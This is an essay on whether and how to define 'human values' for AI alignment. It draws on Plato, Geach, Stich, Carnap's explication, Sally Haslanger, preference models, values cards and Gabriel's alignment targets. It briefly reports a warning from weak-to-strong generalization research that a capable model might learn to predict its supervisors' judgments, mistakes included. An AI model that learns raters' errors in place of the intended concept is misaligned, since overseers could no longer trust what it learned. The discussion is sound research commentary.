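In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder, and he tells Socrates that piety is doing what he is doing. Socrates replies that he wants the one idea that makes all pious acts pious, rather than two or three examples, so that he can measure any action against it. Euthyphro then suggests that piety is whatever the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel about what is good and just, so some acts would be both pious and impious. Anyone who defines good conduct as whatever raters prefer has a similar problem when the raters disagree.

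In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two claims that Geach found in the dialogues. One is that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it. The other is that examples are no use for finding out what the word means. If both were true, nobody could start looking for a definition, because they would need one to recognise examples and couldn't use examples to find one.

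Geach replied that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the words we use to say them. If people broadly agree about examples, they can look for a criterion that fits, and if they agree about a criterion, they can use it to judge examples. The discussion is hopeless only when they agree about neither, because then they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

Scholars dispute whether Socrates made this mistake. In the *Laches*, he accepts that soldiers who hold their place in the line are brave, then asks what they have in common with other brave people. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith take him to mean that people can recognise some instances without a definition, and need one only to judge in general, as an expert does. Wolfsdorf disagrees. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reproaches himself for calling parts of speeches beautiful when he can't say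 what beauty is, and nothing suggests these were difficult cases. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) accepts that Plato put definitions first but argues that this was no fallacy, given his idea of knowledge.

Even on the strict reading, people can have beliefs about examples before they have a definition. Wolfsdorf notes that in the *Crito*, Socrates firmly believes it would be unjust to escape from prison but doesn't claim to know it. Someone who labels examples for an AI system needs only beliefs of this kind. She can be right that forging a signature is dishonest without meeting Plato's standard for knowledge.

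### Whether people have definitions to find

Geach left open the possibility that a definition exists and that people could find it by examining cases. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, a chapter first published in 1993, questions this. His argument has four steps:

1. Philosophers test a definition by comparing it with what we would say about real and imagined cases, such as the friend's weapons.
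2. This makes most sense if we already tacitly know necessary and sufficient conditions, and this knowledge guides our judgments about the cases.
3. Psychological research suggests that such conditions play little or no part in how people sort things into categories.
4. If moral concepts are like the concepts that psychologists have studied, the conditions that philosophers are looking for do not exist.

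Stich makes the same argument about a discussion he often led in class. Most of his students thought it acceptable to raise pigs for food but were horrified by the idea of rich gourmets raising human babies for food. He asked them for the morally relevant difference. It couldn't be intelligence, because an adult pig is more intelligent than a baby. When students appealed to the baby's potential, he imagined babies genetically altered to lack it. When they appealed to species, he asked them to suppose that Icelanders turned out to be a different species. Some students concluded that eating pigs was wrong too, and a few told him years later that they had been vegetarians ever since.

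If Stich is right about concepts, a student's failure to name one difference that separates every case doesn't prove that her view is arbitrary. She may be judging by resemblance to remembered cases, guided by many smaller differences. She still needs some reason for treating pigs as she does, because people's remembered cases can reflect prejudices.

Stich kept his conclusion conditional because he knew of no empirical studies of how people represent moral concepts such as justice. Pölzler and Hannikainen point out that a few already existed, including Coleman and Kay's on lying and Hampton's on crimes and just decisions.

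The second step is the most doubtful. Stich himself discusses an alternative from John Rawls, who compared moral judgment to grammar. Speakers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and linguists use these judgments to work out the rules. Moral judgments might likewise come from many complicated principles. Testing proposals against cases would then be a sensible method, and philosophers would have failed to find short definitions because the principles are too complicated to state briefly.

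### Simple definitions and counterexamples

William Ramsey had made a related argument in 1992. As Pölzler and Hannikainen summarise this line of thought, if people represent a concept in a non-classical way, no analysis of it can be both simple and robust. A simple analysis has only a few necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, and a robust one has no intuitive counterexamples.

Many philosophers define basic needs, for example, as things people require to avoid serious harm. Nicole Hassoun objects that some ten-year-olds in developing countries work and will never go to secondary school. Missing school doesn't make them worse off than they were before, so on her view it doesn't harm them, yet most of them seem to need an education. If "basic need" has a prototype, people will keep finding such cases, because something may lack the feature a definition makes necessary and still have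 enough of the others to count as a basic need.

A definition could avoid counterexamples by including the whole prototype. Pölzler and Hannikainen sketch such a definition for basic needs. It gives a weight of 0.8 to being necessary for survival, 0.7 to being necessary to avoid serious harm and 0.2 to being necessary for flourishing, and anything that scores at least 1.0 is a basic need. They intend the full list to include more features, and they warn that a definition of this kind would be messy to use.

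With only these three features, however, someone judging by the weighted prototype would sort everything exactly as someone using the simple definition "necessary for survival" would. Anything people need to survive, they also need in order to avoid serious harm, so it scores at least 1.5 and passes. Anything else scores at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and fails.

The result changes with more features and more even weights. If a need had to have at least five of ten independent, equally weighted features, 252 different sets of five would be just enough, and no single feature would be necessary. A philosopher could still define the concept as "at least five of these ten", but Wittgenstein would have called that playing with words. Ramsey's conclusion is therefore plausible for concepts with many features of similar importance, but it doesn't follow for every concept that has a prototype.

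### Two replies from philosophers

Weatherson replied in 2003 that findings about everyday categories may not extend to the concepts philosophers study. Pölzler and Hannikainen designed their experiments on basic needs partly to answer him, and they conclude that philosophers can no longer assume without argument that their concepts are classical. That seems fair, but a single vague condition could also explain their results, and Hampton's results for "just decision" were mixed. Neither side can settle the matter for all value concepts at once.

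The other reply is that how people store a concept doesn't determine what the concept applies to. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before chemists defined it as the element with 79 protons. The definition correctly excludes fool's gold, whatever prototype people had in mind. Weatherson also argued that a simple theory can be correct even if it conflicts with some of our intuitions about cases.

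This reply is right about gold, but it is harder to apply to values. Chemists could discover what samples of gold had in common beneath their appearance. For fairness or honesty to work the same way, something other than people's judgments would have to make one definition correct. Some philosophers believe in moral facts of this kind, such as Boyd's clusters of mutually supporting goods, though a cluster would not provide a classical definition. Even people who believe in moral facts usually have to look for them by judging cases, and few would give up their judgment about the friend's weapons to save Cephalus's definition.

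### The dispute among AI researchers

Smart and colleagues object that alignment papers leave "values" undefined and rely on background knowledge readers may not share. They cite Heidy Khlaaf, who considers measurements of a system's alignment with values subjective at best, and Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, who in 2023 described "alignment" as an empty signifier, or a "rhetorical placeholder" for something people aspire to. People with quite different aims can all say they favour alignment.

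Some alignment researchers would rather drop the phrase "human values" because it could mean what people want now, what they would want after long reflection, or what is morally good. They think writers should say which they mean. Others use the phrase because it is vague. They think the hard problem is making a system reliably pursue any goal at all, and that naming an exact goal would only start an argument about whether it was the right one.

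Leaving "human values" vague is defensible in research that would be the same whatever the goal. A method for detecting whether a model hides its reasoning, for example, doesn't depend on whether the model should serve people's present or considered wishes. But a developer who pays raters to compare responses has already chosen a goal in practice, and calling it "human values" makes the choice harder to see.

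An experiment from OpenAI suggests how training could proceed without a definition. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker models, which made many mistakes. They wanted to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

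share recovered = (result − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the weaker model's accuracy, "strong" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weaker model's labels. If these were 60%, 90% and 75%, the share would be 15/30, or one half. Burns and colleagues found roughly that share when they trained GPT-4 on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, apparently because it already represented something close to the right distinction and the labels only had to pick it out.

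If models acquire a good concept of fairness from human writing, developers might similarly need only enough examples to indicate which concept they mean. But the strong models recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, a task closer to learning values. Burns and colleagues also warn that a very capable model might learn to predict its supervisors' judgments, including their mistakes. Labels alone may not show a model whether it should learn what is fair or what raters will call fair.

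Burns and colleagues also relied on correct answers to measure success. Developers who want to know whether a model has learned fairness need cases whose answers they already trust, including some that raters tend to get wrong. They don't need a definition, but they still need to agree on examples or on a criterion, which is Geach's minimum.

### What different purposes require

People can make a term less vague without giving it a classical definition. They can agree on examples or adopt a working criterion, which is a rule clear enough that different people usually get the same result, even if it suits only one purpose and has exceptions.

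Agreed examples are usually enough for communication if they include a case where the possible meanings differ. Two researchers who both want an assistant to respect human values will agree that it shouldn't help a murderer. They may not discover that they mean different things until they consider Gabriel's smoker, when one would have the assistant order his cigarettes and the other would have it leave them out. After that, they can say "instructions" or "informed preferences" and understand each other, although neither term has a strict definition. Examples are especially useful between languages, because people use "immoral" and *bu daode* so differently.

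Researchers have to choose a working criterion before they measure anything. In their own survey, Smart and colleagues used a rubric to judge whether each paper defines or describes value. The question doesn't specify how much counts as a description, so two careful readers could answer it differently. A rule about this would make their answers easier to compare. But researchers don't all need the same criterion. Huang and colleagues counted many things as values that Schwartz would not, and readers can still compare the results as long as they know about the difference.

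Training depends mainly on examples. Stich suggests that moral teachers prefer parables and stories to definitions because people may store moral knowledge in that form. Language models may differ from people here, and developers can also train them on written principles. A principle can apply where there are no examples, but it may be wrong there. A household robot that followed Cephalus's definition would give the weapons back to the madman. A few examples of justified refusals would help more than a neater statement of the rule, and the principle would be safer if developers treated it as a revisable summary of cases.

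Accountability needs the most precision, because someone must be able to show that a developer broke a promise. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives, and that the Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method makes the models value-aligned. They say nobody had independently evaluated the method. Their source is earlier work by their co-author Kris Shrishak, so confirmation from the Parliament would be useful.

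Even with a perfect definition of "human values", the Parliament would still have had only the company's word that the models met it. An independent test of narrower promises would have been more useful. For example, the contract could have required that every document the assistant cites exists in the archive and that every quotation matches the original. These conditions are nearly as exact as a classical definition, and an inspector could check them without any theory of value. Lawmakers similarly set exact conditions for the offence of receiving stolen goods without first defining crime.

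If a supplier promises that its assistant will treat users fairly, no short list of conditions is likely to cover every complaint. The contract could instead list clear cases of unfair treatment and name someone to decide the rest, as courts decide what counts as "reasonable". That person should be independent of the supplier, because the supplier would have an incentive to choose a criterion its system already meets.

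## Replacing "human values" with a more exact concept

Someone who finds "human values" too vague for a particular task can also replace it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this method in 1950 and named it explication, which means deliberately replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose.

### Carnap's fish

Carnap's example of replacing a concept with a more exact one was "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales. Zoologists wanted a concept about which they could state general truths, so they replaced "fish" with one that Carnap called *piscis*. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) simplifies its definition to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This excludes whales, which are warm-blooded, though fishmongers could go on using the old concept.

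The first step is to clarify which use of the old concept needs replacing, usually with clear examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* mentions the logician Alfred Tarski, who replaced "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" but left "true friend" alone. The second step is to give explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

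- similarity (people can use the new concept instead of the old one for the purpose in question)
- exactness (the new concept is less vague)
- fruitfulness (it appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws)
- simplicity (its definition and those statements are simple)

Simplicity mattered least to Carnap, who used it mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well on his other criteria. His similarity criterion lets a replacement differ greatly from the original concept. Whales clearly counted as fish before zoologists replaced "fish" with *piscis*, so the zoologists did more than settle borderline cases. Brun adds that *piscis* would be an improvement even if it were exactly as vague as "fish", because biologists can say much more about it. He therefore asks only that a replacement be no vaguer than the original. On that view, a replacement for "human values"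 could be worth having even if it left many borderline cases.

Carnap also didn't think that each concept has one correct replacement. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean either of two things:

P(H | E) > t, so H is now probable (t is some threshold)

P(H | E) > P(H), so H is more probable than it was before

If a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 10%, it confirms the disease in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of raising its probability above a threshold of, say, 50%. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to assumptions that were each true of only one of the two senses of confirmation. Arguments about "human values" could go wrong in the same way if one premise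 is about what people want and another is about what is good for them.

### Does a replacement change the subject?

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. The woman deciding whether to leave her sick father could object similarly if an assistant told her which option scored higher on a function fitted to her past choices.

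Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some tasks. A bacteriologist who cuts her samples with a microtome, a precision slicing instrument, is not evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson had in mind people whose problem is about the ordinary concept.

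Maher's better reply is that explication can help answer the original question without replacing it. Suppose people ask whether an assistant that reorders a smoker's cigarettes respects human values, and a researcher asks instead whether it satisfies the smoker's informed preferences. Trying to state the new question may reveal that the old one was incomplete, since nobody had specified whether the smoker's present or considered wishes count. If the new concept has matched people's judgments in other cases, applying it here also provides some evidence about this case. And the researcher can translate the argument back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces anyone.

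The second of these benefits is the least certain for values. As Scott Alexander argued about happiness, two concepts can agree on every familiar case and differ on unfamiliar ones. So a replacement that has worked well for shopping advice may poorly predict what people would think of a blissful life on drugs.

### What the concept is for, and who controls the word

Carnap wanted concepts for use in theories. Philosophers now use "conceptual engineering" for the wider activity of assessing and improving concepts for any purpose, including political ones. In an influential example from 2000, Sally Haslanger asked what we want the concept of a woman for, and answered that it should help people recognise and fight injustice. Roughly, she defined women as people whom a society subordinates because of bodily features that it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction.

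This definition leaves out women who are not subordinated. Haslanger accepted that consequence because she wanted the concept to pick out an injustice that those women do not suffer. Her critics consider the exclusion a serious fault, since people have other reasons to care about who counts as a woman. Whether it is a fault depends heavily on the definition's stated purpose.

Herman Cappelen is more doubtful about efforts to make concepts more exact, although he thinks people should keep trying. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that what a word means depends on its history, on experts and on many other facts that speakers don't know about and can't control. If so, Anthropic's researchers could stipulate in a paper that an assistant aligned with human values is helpful, honest and harmless, but they couldn't make the phrase mean that to the public, who would still take it to promise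 something broader. A new term would mislead fewer people, which is one advantage of *piscis* over a redefined "fish".

### Three proposed replacements

The most common replacement for "human values" is the satisfaction of preferences, which a system infers from people's choices. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that researchers usually allow for mistaken choices with a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

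P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is her expected utility from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

In "Defining Human Values for Value Learners" (2016), Kaj Sotala argued that preference is an insufficient definition and looked for a better one in the brain. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a situation s onwards:

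V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ the weight on later rewards. Sotala suggested that the brain computes something similar, and that human values are the mental representations that encode it through the feelings attached to them, which vary with context. For example, if someone feels bad at the thought of deceiving a friend, that feeling partly encodes her brain's estimate of the rewards that would follow.

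*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) builds on the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor and defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where she can catch up with a dear friend. She needs it to be open, which is only a practical requirement. She also wants it to be intimate enough for a real conversation, and this criterion expresses a value because it concerns something she cherishes.

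They then define a value more precisely as a set of criteria that a person attends to together in a certain kind of choice, and considers attending to them part of living well. This definition divides "honesty" into several values. One person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand him, and a third to whether his words feel true to himself.

### A trial with 500 Americans

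Klingefjord and colleagues tested a way of collecting such values on 500 people who matched the United States population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask an assistant: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

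A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what the assistant should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about choices they had made, or about someone they admired, until it could list what the participant paid attention to. It put the list on a "values card" with a title and a summary. About 97% of participants reached this stage, and the median participant finished the process in 15 minutes.

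Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the leading values in each context, they used PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. In a common version, the score of a value v is

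score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / n_u

where the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and n_u is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose, as an invented example, that participants judge asking questions wiser than listing opinions, and helping the girl put her own view into words wiser than asking questions. The last two values have won one comparison each, but their scores are 0.28 and 0.39, because helping her find words gets credit for beating a value that had itself beaten another.

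| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their own value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Chose a value from their own question when offered it | 38.2% |
| Chose a value from another question when offered it | 38.3% |

The approval figures are encouraging for such divisive questions. But when participants judged whether their value had a fair place in the graph, they saw only that value and two neighbours, one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, so the figures don't measure approval of the graph as a whole.

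The stories are a more serious weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A good check would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story for the opposite change, and keep only the arrows whose reverse those participants don't endorse.

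Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the values of people with relevant expertise rose to the top. In 60 of the conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they most often expressed was "informed autonomy". That value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This evidence is thin, because only 22% of those 60 conversations, or about 13, produced that value.

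### Judging the replacements by Carnap's criteria

Preferences do worst on similarity. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Edelman co-wrote, preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals. A person who watches videos until three in the morning may love films or may be unable to stop, and her choices look the same either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out those reasons and values. A utility function also has to rank any two options or treat them as equal, but the woman with the sick father may not have ranked hers at all.

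Sotala's definition is closer to what people mean, since most people have strong feelings about what they value. But cravings also involve strong feelings, so the definition seems to count the smoker's longing for a cigarette as one of his values. It may also miss values held without much feeling, such as a steady concern for people who will live centuries from now. Klingefjord and colleagues can exclude the craving, as long as the smoker doesn't consider attending to it part of living well.

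A person's choices don't determine the numbers in the preference account's formula, even though having a formula makes that account look the most exact. Suppose a man takes the bus rather than the train on 88% of days. If β is 1, the bus must be worth 2 units more to him, because e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. If β is 2, the bus is worth only 1 unit more. A negative β means he tends to choose what he likes less, so if β is −1, the train is worth 2 units more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out such absurd hypotheses.

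Sotala's definition would be exact if neuroscientists could identify the representations he describes and measure the feelings attached to them. Until they can, it mostly replaces one vague idea with another about the brain. The values cards are clearly more exact than the word "honesty", because a person can compare an assistant's reply with each item on the list, although Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction between instrumental and other criteria is a bit vague. The researchers take the near-identical rates of 38.2% and 38.3% to show that the values apply beyond the question that produced them, but the rates might also be similar because the cards are too general to settle much about abortion, homework or riots.

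Carnap's idea of fruitfulness needs some adjustment here, because alignment researchers want to build things as well as formulate laws. Brun allows for this by counting usefulness in deciding practical problems as one of a theory's virtues. Preferences have been by far the most fruitful replacement so far. Economists have proved that any ranking of uncertain outcomes can be expressed as a utility function if it satisfies certain axioms, and developers have built their main training methods on preference data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward function is suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. The method seems suitable for choosing a delivery route, but not for advising the woman about her father.

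Sotala's proposal could be fruitful in psychology, where it might help explain how experience changes what people value, but it gives developers less practical guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that raters could judge each reply by the leading value for its context. They hadn't yet trained a model on a moral graph when they published their trial, so the graph's practical fruitfulness was still unproven.

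Preferences are also simpler than the other replacements, which probably helps explain their popularity. But by Carnap's standard, simplicity should count only between replacements that are otherwise about equally good, and these are not equally good.

### Several concepts in place of one

All three proposals assume that a single concept should replace "human values". The two concepts of confirmation suggest that several concepts could replace it, each in different contexts. Each of Gabriel's six targets for a designer is a candidate in some contexts, and he gives reasons why none will do in all of them. The table pairs each target with a problem he raises.

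| Target | What the system does | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | My behaviour reveals little about rare emergencies |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | I could know all the facts and still want to hurt someone |
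| Interests | What is good for me | Stealing may be good for me, but I have no right to do it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about what that is |

Some of these targets are more exact than others. A tester can usually check whether a system followed an instruction, but can only estimate what a smoker would want if he were fully informed. The last row still uses the word "values", so it names the hardest part of the old concept without replacing it.

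Gabriel favours principles that combine the targets. For example, a system could follow a person's wishes unless that would harm someone else, in line with John Stuart Mill's harm principle.

The right combination may vary from system to system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each one with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on a patient's overall care and on speaking up for the patient, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference and produce a system that suits neither job.

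Narrow concepts for particular roles can lose descriptive detail. Li explains the philosophical distinction between thin concepts, such as "good", which mainly evaluate, and thick ones, such as "cruel", which also describe. If a system's only data is that people prefer one reply to another, it has no record of whether they found the rejected reply cruel, dishonest or merely dull. *Full-Stack Alignment* therefore proposes "thick models of value", which would represent more of the structure of people's values and of the reasons that justify them. Such models are less simple than Carnap would prefer, but he ranked similarity and fruitfulness above simplicity.

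### Who may choose, and what drops out

Zoologists could replace "fish" without asking anyone because the new concept was mainly for their own use. They lost that freedom when the concept began to affect other people. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law requiring the inspection of fish oil applied to whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that they counted as fish under this law.

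When a developer replaces "human values" with a more exact concept, the choice affects outsiders from the start because it shapes the advice millions of people receive. Expertise in machine learning gives the developer no special authority over what those people's values are. If Carnap is right that there is no single correct replacement, the developer also can't defend the choice just by calling the definition true. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards.

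Such negotiations are hard to organise fairly. Li describes research by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI. Their rules differed from those of developers, which is a good reason to include them. But Li warns that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, and some have much better means of doing so than others. Paying people for their time would help, as would letting them question the concept itself as well as say what it should include.

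The trial of values cards shows why questioning the concept matters. Participants supplied the values, but the researchers had already decided what could count as one. Someone who began with "abortion is murder" had to talk about their own choices until the chatbot found something they paid attention to. Two of the resulting criteria were about helping the girl find people with more experience and helping her see her life through an older person's eyes. A participant could sincerely endorse both and still think that the most important consideration, whether abortion kills someone, had been left out. The researchers found no sign that people with more ideological opening answers felt less well represented, which is some evidence against this worry. But they asked whether the values expressed what people care about, and a person can say yes even if something important is missing.

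Whether leaving out cases is a fault depends on whether they mattered to the concept's purpose. *Piscis* is better without whales, and biologists lost nothing they needed by excluding them, because they could study whales as mammals. If a developer replaces "human values" with informed preferences, a person's unfair treatment of strangers may stop counting as a problem, and the rest of the system might not deal with it.

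Before adopting a replacement, a developer could therefore list clear cases that the old concept covers and the new one doesn't, and ask the people affected which cases they are willing to give up. If they want to keep a case, the developer could revise the new concept or add a separate rule, such as a limit on harm to others. The list would have to come from people who still use the old, inexact concept, so the developer can't discard the old concept once the new one is ready.
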